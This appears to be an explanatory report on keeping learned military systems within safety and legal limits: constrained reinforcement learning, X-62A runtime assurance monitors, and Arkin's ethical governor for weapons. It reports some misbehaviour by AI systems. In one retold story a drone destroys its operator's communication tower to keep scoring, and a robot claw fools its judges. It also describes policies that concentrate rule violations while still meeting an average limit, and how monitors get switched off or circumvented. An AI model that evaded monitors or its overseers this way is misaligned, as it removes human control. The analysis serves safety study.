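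The limit also applies to an average, so it does not rule out individual violations. If $d$ is 0.01 violations per mission, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be expected to produce about 10 violations in 1,000 missions. If each mission independently has a 1% chance of one violation, the chance of completing all 1,000 without any is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of more than 10 is about 42%.

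Those violations can all occur in one kind of mission. If one mission in ten takes place near a clinic, a policy that breaks the rule in 10% of those missions and never anywhere else has an average of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is still within the limit.

Maximising reward can favour such a policy. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, give an example with two equally likely situations and a 5% limit on rule-breaking. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and is always safe in situation A, but it breaks a rule 10% of the time in situation B. Standing down earns 0.3 and breaks nothing. If the limit applies to the average, the best choice is the cautious plan in both situations, for a reward of 0.8. If the limit must hold in each situation separately, the planner has to stand down in B, and the average reward falls to 0.55. *ProSh*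 (2025) contains a starker case, in which the best policy under an average limit of 0.5 uses all the risk the limit allows by taking the risky action half of the time.

Wagner and colleagues think that such budgets are appropriate for wear and battery use, for example, but not for collisions with people, for which they set the limit to zero. Because the quantity being limited can't be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero, so in theory they are prohibited. Training a policy to meet this limit is difficult, and no finite number of clean trials can prove that it has done so. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the probability that a run contains any violation. This is stricter about repeated violations within one run, but a limit of 1% would still allow violations in about ten of every 1,000 missions.

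A record without violations can also mislead, because a robot that always stands down never breaks a rule. Bagci and colleagues point out that 59 trials without a violation are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan violates a limit at most 5% of the time. A learner that avoids every risky option may never run those trials, and its record would be the same whether or not an acceptable plan existed.

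### Keeping learning away from the weapon

Engineers can reasonably reply to much of this that nobody has to let a learned policy control the weapon. Deborah Lee James, a former US Air Force Secretary, expected drones to learn things like evasive manoeuvres, but doubted that the Air Force would let them switch targets on their own if that would kill people. In Hamilton's story, if the weapon couldn't fire without a signal from the operator, the drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower, because it could no longer score.

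This seems right for that story, though it is less clear which functions are harmless. An evasive manoeuvre can determine where a crippled aircraft comes down, and the choice of route determines which targets the operator sees. A drone that earned points for approved strikes might even learn to film trucks from angles that make approval more likely, much as the claw learned to fool its judges. The light on the Lausanne robots changed where the other robots went, even though it seemed to be their most harmless output because it carried no penalty and moved nothing.

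The other version of the reply lets the policy learn within a limit that learning can't change. Bagci and colleagues did something like this for air-strike plans in a commercial wargame. The rules were that crewed aircraft must survive, keep a fuel reserve and stay out of closed airspace. A learner without limits broke at least one rule in 44% of its test missions. One method that limited the average violation rate across scenarios could meet that overall limit and still break the rules almost four times as often as allowed in a single scenario. Their own method let the policy choose only among plans that a separate risk model had accepted, with standing down always available. It was the only learner whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in all five scenarios, and it earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained methods. But the risk model was itself learned from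 simulated missions, so any errors in it are also errors in the limit.

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor overrides the learned controller when it is about to cross a safety limit. This avoids this problem if the monitor works by fixed rules. The monitor typically needs an accurate model of how the machine moves, and it needs a limit stated in quantities that the machine can measure, such as altitude or distance to a boundary. The limit cannot depend on whether the truck beside the clinic is still in military use, because the machine cannot measure that.

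## A learned pilot inside fixed safety limits: the X-62A fighter

The US Air Force has been flying learned policies inside such limits since December 2022. Its test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, a policy trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. If the X-62A came too close to any of more than 200 limits, an older and much simpler system would switch the learned pilot off.

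### From the simulator to the dogfight

The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Developers train combat software mostly in simulation because data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains. ACE began with simulated one-on-one dogfights between programs from eight finalist teams. Some programs followed hand-written rules and others relied entirely on learning, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), one team's account. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an AI agent beat a human pilot in all five simulator matches, but that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulations also lacked rules against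 overloading the airframe. Developers added those before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the three test periods. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in all, and sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air.

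One reason for the changes was that simulated flight differed from real flight. Shield AI (2025), one of the developers, wrote that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. The company used the pilots' comments in training and adjusted the agent between sorties.

The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never did during the dogfights.

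Officials declined to tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI had won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights provide decent evidence of that but very little about how well the agents fight.

### The older system underneath

The system that protects the X-62A from its own software dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. The programme did not change this system. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the learned pilots "completely unproven robots", but judged every flight no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

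The trips also made the rapid changes possible. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that its team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Unlike the laundry robot's collar rule, the X-62A's limits are outside the weights that retraining changes. Engineers therefore don't have to prove again that the trips work, although they still have to find out how a new agent fights.

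The safety pilots did not use their switch, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because an automatic trip can disengage the AI first. Kohler does not report the number of trips.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain the general method, runtime assurance, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Their main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. The untrusted controller in this system is the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

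A common version of the method repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it took that action.
3. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a state that the aircraft can maintain, such as level flight, the proposed action goes ahead.
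5. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed. It returns control once the danger has passed.

For a minimum altitude $z_{\min}$, the monitor calculates the margin

$$m(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} z_b(t;x) - z_{\min}$$

where $z_b(t;x)$ is the altitude after $t$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from the state $x$ (position, speed, attitude and so on). A proposed action may go ahead only if the state it leads to has a margin of zero or more.

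Suppose the floor is 5,000 feet and a learned policy is diving at 400 feet per second. Rolling level takes one second. The pull-up then reduces the rate of descent by 125 feet per second every second, which is about what a 5 g pull achieves in a shallow dive. The height lost during recovery is

$$400 \times 1 + \frac{400^2}{2 \times 125} = 1{,}040 \text{ feet}$$

and the recovery takes 4.2 seconds. Say the monitor runs ten times a second, so that the jet falls 40 feet between checks. At 6,100 feet the policy proposes to keep diving. That would take the jet to 6,060 feet, from which a recovery would bottom out at 5,020, so the monitor allows it. At 6,060 feet the policy proposes the same again. From 6,020 feet, however, a recovery would bottom out at 4,980, so the backup takes over. The jet is still 1,060 feet above the floor and has broken no rule. If the monitor waited until the jet reached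 the floor, the jet would sink more than 1,000 feet below it.

The height needed to recover depends on the speed of the dive. At 600 feet per second it is 2,040 feet, almost twice as much as in the first dive. It also depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft. If the real pull-up slowed the descent by only 100 feet per second each second, recovery from the first dive would take 1,200 feet and the jet would drop 140 feet below the floor. Engineers therefore add a buffer. A 300-foot buffer would cover that error and make the backup start about three-quarters of a second earlier.

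Instead of switching abruptly, a monitor can take control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

Here $m$ is again the margin along the predicted backup path, and $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the backup begins to take control. The pilot has almost full control when the margin is large, and the backup has full control when the margin is zero. In 14 tests, a human pilot tried to break limits that included a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a geographic boundary. The jet stayed within those three limits but exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the system's model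 assumed.

No AI flew in those tests. The closest evidence for a learned pilot comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a similar filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a model of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft.

### Why altitude is an easy case

Altitude suits this method because an instrument can measure it, the limit is a number, and pulling up usually works. The jet's position four seconds ahead is also predictable from physics. Auto GCAS needs little more than GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL. A geographic boundary is similar, but the backup maneuver is a turn, such as the 180-degree turn at constant altitude that Singletary and colleagues used.

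Collisions in the air are harder to prevent because the other aircraft moves too. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A wingman 31 metres away is obeying the rule but may already be closing too fast to avoid breaking it. The monitor also relies on an assumption about what the other pilot will do. In the ACE dogfights both sides wanted to avoid a collision, but an enemy might not.

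Limits can also conflict. If a jet is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary, one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe avoids the ground first and may let the jet cross the boundary. That order is surely right over a training range, but it might be wrong at the border of a nuclear-armed neighbour. Someone has to settle the order before the flight.

### The monitor that people switch off

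A monitor that acts earlier is safer but interrupts more often, and the people who rely on it may then relax it or turn it off. One pilot in the Auto GCAS studies thought a single false pull-up would be enough to make pilots do this. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested how airline pilots respond when attackers feed false traffic to their collision-avoidance system. The pilots turned its alerts down after four or five false ones on average, or switched it off after about seven. This is worrying for a weapon, because an enemy who can trigger the monitor may get its operators to switch it off without having to defeat it.

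The designers respond by having the system intervene late and hard. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive". For Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights they derived the standard that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft can recover. In the dive at 400 feet per second, the aircraft covers 600 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the 300-foot buffer is well within the standard.

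The designers also ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

The results support this reply. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. But the reply holds only if the monitor can estimate the last safe moment to within about a second. When a monitor is less precise, its designers must accept more false alarms or more missed dangers.

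### After the dogfights

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In later tests, an agent practised billions of missions in simulation and then evaded simulated surface-to-air missiles in real flight, according to Army Recognition.

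The tests have also become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A work had left out. In April 2026, AI agents used a live infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel campaign tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its user, according to Aerospace Testing International.

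DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot switches between human and AI control. DARPA's next programme will test several agents in combat beyond visual range, and the agency expects the work to contribute to the Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft.

One of those aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, has already flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026), but a learned policy was not necessarily flying it. The tasks such aircraft perform by themselves include taxiing, take-off, patrols along preset waypoints and landing (The Aviationist, 2026), and conventional software can do all of these.

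When a safety trip occurs on the X-62A, the final fallback is for the crew to take control. An uncrewed aircraft needs a fallback that works without a person, such as circling or flying home. Circling, which works well over California, would be a poor choice within range of enemy missiles.

### From flight limits to rules on whom to attack

The same scheme could enforce some rules on attacks. A monitor could prevent a drone from releasing a weapon outside a permitted area, after a deadline or once it has used its allotted shots. The monitor would have to predict where the weapon will land, which is again mostly a physics problem.

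Holding fire is the obvious backup, but it is not always possible or harmless. Suppose a missile takes 12 seconds to reach its target and can turn away only during the first nine. In the last three seconds it can no longer be diverted, like a jet that is too low to pull out of a dive. A loitering munition can keep circling only until its fuel runs out. Soldiers whom the weapon was supposed to protect may also die if it holds fire, so commanders will be under pressure to relax a monitor that blocks too many strikes.

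The larger difficulty is that no instrument can detect whether the truck beside the clinic is still in military use. Engineers could have a neural network score how likely each truck is to be in military use, and have the monitor block attacks on any truck that scores below a threshold. They could then prove that the drone never attacks a low-scoring truck, but this wouldn't prove that the scores are correct, and the law depends on how the truck is actually being used.

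The difference can be large. In an area with 2,000 trucks, 100 might carry soldiers while the other 1,900 are civilian. If the network gives a high score to 95% of the military trucks and 5% of the civilian ones, 95 of each kind pass the threshold. Half of the trucks the monitor would let the drone attack are then civilian, even though the monitor works as designed. Engineers can raise the threshold, but no threshold can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one that looks identical.

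A buffer doesn't help much either. Engineers can estimate how far a pull-up may fall short and add that many feet, but they have no comparable way to calculate how many points to add to a truck's score in case its owner took it back ten minutes ago. Proportionality is harder still, because the monitor would need civilian harm and military value as numbers on a common scale. Arkin's ethical governor, a monitor for legal rules, needs such facts and judgements as input.

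A person could supply the judgement instead. The monitor would then block any attack on a target that a person hadn't approved, and it could cancel the approval after, say, two minutes, because the truck may have changed hands by then. Software can reliably check that an approval exists and is recent, but not whether the person who gave it had noticed the clinic.

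## Software that can forbid a robot to fire: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build such a monitor for the law of war. His ethical governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, using legal rules as limits and holding fire as the fallback. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that Arkin's group generally gets credit for the first program to reason explicitly about ethics.

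### The Army grant

Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He calls the project "a hard sell" in *Ethical Robots* (Communications of the ACM). The grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants, which he thinks may reflect the Pentagon's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

Arkin spent the first year on an opinion survey. He reports in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) that 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Only 11% of respondents were women, and the typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology,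 so the public may well think differently.

The rest of the grant paid for what Arkin called an artificial "conscience", of which the governor is one part.

### The claim that robots could behave better than soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually break the law of war less often than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may one day have better sensors than people have, and it can combine information from more sources in less time. It feels no anger or fear. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers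 could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some.

To compare robots with human troops, Arkin relies on a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. When asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would.

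The survey doesn't show how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat, because "mistreated" covered kicking a civilian or needlessly damaging property. Nobody had built the robot, so its own rate was unknown. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained.

Arkin's point about self-protection also applies to remotely piloted drones, since their pilots are in no danger either. He replies that distance can numb pilots to killing, and that operators have abused these drones too. If so, that is as much a reason to put a governor on the piloted drone as to remove the pilot.

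### The 2008 report to the US Navy

In a Navy-funded study of the same question, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopted Arkin's goal of a robot that commits fewer war crimes than people do. This seemed to them a low standard, given how people behave. They were surprised that the Pentagon's then-recent 25-year plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

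Most of Lin and colleagues' advice concerns how to program such a robot. A robot that only follows rules may do something horrible in a situation its programmers did not imagine. One that only learns from experience has nothing to guide it in a new situation, and if it learns with a neural network, it can't explain its choices. They therefore recommended combining rules with machine learning. The rules they proposed were the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when and how troops may use force. These would replace a full morality, which nobody knew how to program, and commanders would send the robot only into situations it could handle.

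They also considered the worry that robots would make wars easier to start because fewer of a country's own soldiers would die. They answered that the same argument would count against better armour. This is a decent reply to anyone who objects to robots but not to armour, although it doesn't show that the effect is small.

Arkin disagreed with the Navy report about learning. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan kept neural networks out of every ethical component so that people could inspect and correct the rules. A lawyer can therefore read the governor's rules, unlike the laundry robot's rule about collars, which nobody can read. In a later interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explained that he feared a learning robot would start to generalise its targets in the field.

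### The four parts

The governor is the last check in a larger design. An earlier component, ethical behavioural control, builds constraints into each of the robot's behaviours so that the robot proposes fewer unlawful attacks. The governor then checks whatever the robot proposes. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within a safe speed. Because Arkin's governor is a separate component, engineers could in principle add it to an existing robot.

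The ethical adaptor works after a strike. If the damage is worse than the robot had estimated, a score that Arkin calls guilt goes up, and the robot becomes less likely to use that weapon again in similar circumstances. If this happens often enough, the robot stops firing altogether. The robot is learning in use, but as Arkin describes it, this learning can only make it more restrained. The weakness is that the robot has to detect the harm. If its software mistakes a taxi for an army jeep before the strike and again afterwards, the guilt score does not rise.

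The fourth part, the responsibility advisor, shows operators what they are authorising before a mission and handles any attempt to override the governor.

### From sensor data to permission to fire

In the prototype, which Arkin's laboratory completed in 2009, each rule is a record in a database. The record contains the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, its current status (active or inactive), a description in plain English, and a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the formula is true if the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

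Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the database from one mission to the next, and the design requires two people's permission to change them. The rules of engagement are loaded separately for each mission. Somebody has to translate both from ordinary language into logic.

When the control software proposes an attack, the design works like this:

1. The perception software assigns the target to a class, such as "combatant", with a certainty $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The certainty must reach a threshold $\tau$ that people set before the mission.
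2. A program turns sensor readings, maps and orders into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the robot may fire) or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. The governor tests these statements against every active prohibition. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It then tests the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must apply.
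5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep civilian harm within a permitted level.

If $F_1, F_2, \dots$ are the prohibitions, $O_1, O_2, \dots$ the obligations, and $P$ means that the search in step 5 succeeded, the whole rule is

$$\text{fire} = (\lambda \ge \tau) \;\wedge\; \neg(F_1 \vee F_2 \vee \dots) \;\wedge\; (O_1 \vee O_2 \vee \dots) \;\wedge\; P$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not".

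The obligations are unusual because Arkin and colleagues wanted every shot to be based on an order that a person had written and accepted. If the orders don't cover a target, the robot holds fire, even if the law doesn't protect that target.

The design is less cautious about facts. A prohibition can block an attack only if the software has identified the thing it protects. If a clinic is missing from the map and the cameras don't pick it up, the software has no statement about a clinic to match against the rule on medical facilities. Only the threshold $\tau$ resembles the law's presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, and it covers the target, not the surroundings.

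After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule caused the block, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. If it blocked the attack because the target had surrendered or was wounded, the robot is supposed to notify friendly forces so they can take the target prisoner.

### How the software weighs civilian harm

Step 5 is the governor's version of proportionality. A person rates the military importance of the target from 1 to 5, and a table gives the greatest civilian harm that the robot may cause:

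| Importance of the target | Greatest harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the positions from which the robot could release that weapon, discards those that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least estimated harm to people and buildings. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, the program repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

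The developers acknowledged that they had invented the table and the weapon data for their demonstration. Still, the table allows a target of importance 5 to justify every level of harm it lists, whereas the law bans excessive harm however important the target is.

### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The developers set its control software to attack every enemy it identified, which left the governor as the only restraint.

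In one scenario the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The scenario copied a real case from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The convoy had an importance of 2, so the robot was allowed to cause only low harm. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It found one that would spare both, and it permitted the strike even though people in the taxi might die.

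The taxi deserves a closer look. In the invented data a GBU-12 had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20% chance but endangered civilians only within 20 feet. If the drone fired all four Hellfires and their chances were independent, the chance of success would be

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

and the people in the taxi would probably live. The duty of precaution extends to the choice of weapon, so a commander ought at least to consider this. The published algorithm never makes the comparison, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm the table permits. A programmer could fix that, but someone would then have to decide how much success to give up for the sake of a taxi.

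The more serious limitation is that the simulator supplied the facts. It labelled the convoy as hostile and identified the hospital and the taxi for the software. The demonstrations therefore show that the governor can apply rules correctly when it has true information, but they are no evidence that a robot could obtain that information from a camera.

### Sensors and civilians

Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey argue that machines can't recognise the subtle cues that distinguish a civilian from a fighter, or a fighter who is surrendering from one who isn't. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this objection to the governor, because the robot has to classify the situation before any coded rule can help, and classifying it is very hard even for people when fighters wear no uniforms.

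Even a much better detector than the one in the example of the 2,000 trucks doesn't help if lawful targets are rarer too. Imagine a town with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are lawful targets. A detector finds 95% of the lawful targets and raises a false alarm for only 1% of the others. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 lawful targets and 9.9 of the 990 civilian vehicles, so the share of flagged vehicles that the robot may attack is

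$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 990 \times 0.01} = \frac{9.5}{19.4} \approx 49\%$$

The false alarm rate is a fifth of the rate for the trucks, but lawful targets are also a fifth as common, so about half of the flagged vehicles are again civilian. To reduce the civilian share to 5%, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

The governor's certainty threshold may not catch this. If the developers tested the detector on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 99% of the vehicles it flagged would be lawful targets, so the software might reasonably report a certainty of 0.99. In the town, only 49% of flagged vehicles are lawful targets, but the software would still report 0.99, and a governor with a threshold of 0.95 would permit fire on all of them.

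Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies to the critics that the principle of distinction mainly governs how people use weapons and rarely condemns a weapon itself. An army may therefore use a machine with poor judgement where little judgement is needed. The arithmetic supports him. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles in a desert are enemy tanks, the same detector flags 855 tanks and one civilian vehicle. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* likewise objects to critics who treat reliability as one simple measure. The detector is wrong about half of the vehicles it flags in the town, but about only one in 856 in the desert.

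In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Arkin (2014) proposes using lethal autonomous robots only for special missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. He would use them in wars between states but not against insurgents, and he suggests dropping leaflets so that civilians keep away.

This is a good answer as long as someone knows roughly what share of the vehicles are lawful targets and that share doesn't change. But the share can change quickly if the tanks withdraw into the town. Wars between states don't keep military and civilian vehicles apart either. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults.

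A robot could also take a second look, and Arkin's design allows for tactics that raise its certainty. If a second sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would flag nine lawful targets in the town and, on average, 0.1 civilian vehicles. But such mistakes are seldom independent, since a civilian truck that looks military from above is quite likely to look military from the side too.

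Arkin can fairly reply that a soldier with the same error rates would do no better in the town. Whether soldiers actually do better has to be measured, by comparing soldiers and robots in the same places and with the same mixture of vehicles.

Wood explains that the law protects people whom an attacker *should* recognise as surrendering or incapacitated, whatever the attacker believes. A robot must therefore either recognise such people or attack only when the enemy is clearly still able to fight. The governor has a rule for prisoners, but in 2014 Arkin still listed how to recognise surrender and wounds as an open research question.

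### Proportionality without a common measure

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could do the reasoning needed to judge whether a response is proportional. Better cameras would not settle, for example, how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a bridge.

Arkin's design largely avoids that reasoning. A person assigns the target's importance, and the table turns it into a limit on harm, so the machine only has to estimate the harm and look up the answer. One advantage is that the standards are set out more plainly than most soldiers could state their own. A commander, a lawyer and later a court can read all 20 combinations of importance and harm in the table.

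People make the judgement in advance, but a target's importance can change during the mission. A truck may have an importance of 2 when the mission begins and 4 two hours later, once it has loaded missiles. A target can also become less important, and then the robot may cause harm that nobody would still think justified. In 2014 Arkin listed assessing military necessity in the field as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the robot needs either a working radio link, so that a person can update the number, or a short mission.

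### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even a robot that could tell war crimes from lawful attacks would be unacceptable. According to Arkin and colleagues, he argues that the law of war requires someone to be responsible for a possible war crime. Sparrow thinks that blaming the commander, the obvious candidate, for what an autonomous machine did would be unjust to both the commander and the victims.

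Arkin addresses the question of who is responsible for the robot's actions with a program called the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, operators log in with their name, military number and date of last training. They choose from missions that a superior has approved, then read and confirm every obligation that could lead the robot to fire. The program shows them related cases from the news and any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code are responsible for their own part.

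Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor with one experimenter who posed as a naive user, and it displayed the right rules. The test did not establish whether soldiers would read the rules or click past them, as people often do with software licences.

The advisor helps with mistakes in the rules. If the robot bombs a school because nobody wrote a rule about schools, investigators can find out who wrote and approved the list. It does less for mistakes in perception. If a learned detector mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, no one wrote that error into the detector, and typing a name doesn't give the operator any control over it.

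Sparrow's argument is weaker when people know the error rates. A commander who sends the robot into the town, knowing that half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian, acts recklessly and can justly be blamed. The responsibility gap remains when the commander had good reason to trust the machine and it failed. People may find this particularly hard to accept, since 40% of respondents in Arkin's survey held the autonomous robot itself responsible for its errors to a significant extent. *Warfare* (2026) still lists accountability gaps among the main issues with autonomous weapons.

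### The override

Arkin's design lets people override the governor in both directions. One operator can stop the robot from firing by pressing a button. People can also make it fire against the rules, on the theory that a commander might have to break the law to prevent a catastrophe, but two authorised people must each send a code. The operator must first read and acknowledge every rule that the attack would break, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

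Leaving it out seems right, both because soldiers might abuse it and because a small error in the code around a sound rule could defeat the rule. The paper combines the governor's decision with the operator's by an "exclusive or", so an active override reverses the governor's decision. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop the robot. The target then drives up to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, it reverses that refusal, and the robot can fire. Engineers can prevent this with separate controls for "stop" and "fire", and Arkin did describe two separate overrides to Communications of the ACM.

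A commander who finds the governor inconvenient can get around it without the override. People set the certainty threshold, the kill zone and the importance of the target before each mission, and every rule can be switched off. Changing these settings is less conspicuous than using the override, which requires two codes and alerts the lawyers. In the Surgeon General's survey, just under 10% of soldiers and marines said their unit modified its rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

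### Weapons that only recognise what they must not hit

A narrower proposal avoids most of these problems by giving the software less to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) consider it too error-prone for software to reason about everything the law permits. In their scheme, people choose the target as usual, and the weapon carries software that recognises only protected symbols (such as the red cross), protected places and signs of surrender. If any of these appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon abandons the attack.

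Mistakes by this weapon do less harm than mistakes by a robot that picks its own targets, which may kill a civilian when it raises a false alarm. A false alarm by this weapon cancels a lawful strike, and if it misses a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned strikes would unexpectedly hit a marked hospital or aid station, and that the software recognises 80% of the markings and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other strikes. It would then prevent four of those five strikes and cancel about 20 lawful attacks. For the patients, the software is plainly worth having. But the air force will find that five out of six cancellations were mistakes, and may react as the airline pilots did to false collision alerts.

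The scheme also covers only a small part of the harm, because most civilians carry no emblem. In one tragedy that Galliott and Scholz mention, a guided bomb struck a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived, and passenger trains display no protected symbol. The software also responds only to things the strike's planners did not know about. If they already knew about the clinic beside the truck and decided to attack anyway, the software does not stop the weapon.

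The obvious countermeasure is to fake protected signs. An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which would be perfidy, the war crime of abusing protected status. Galliott and Scholz reply that planners can check suspicious markings with the Red Cross and program the weapon to account for any fakes they identify. That works for a building, but a truck with a freshly painted cross may be gone before anyone has checked.

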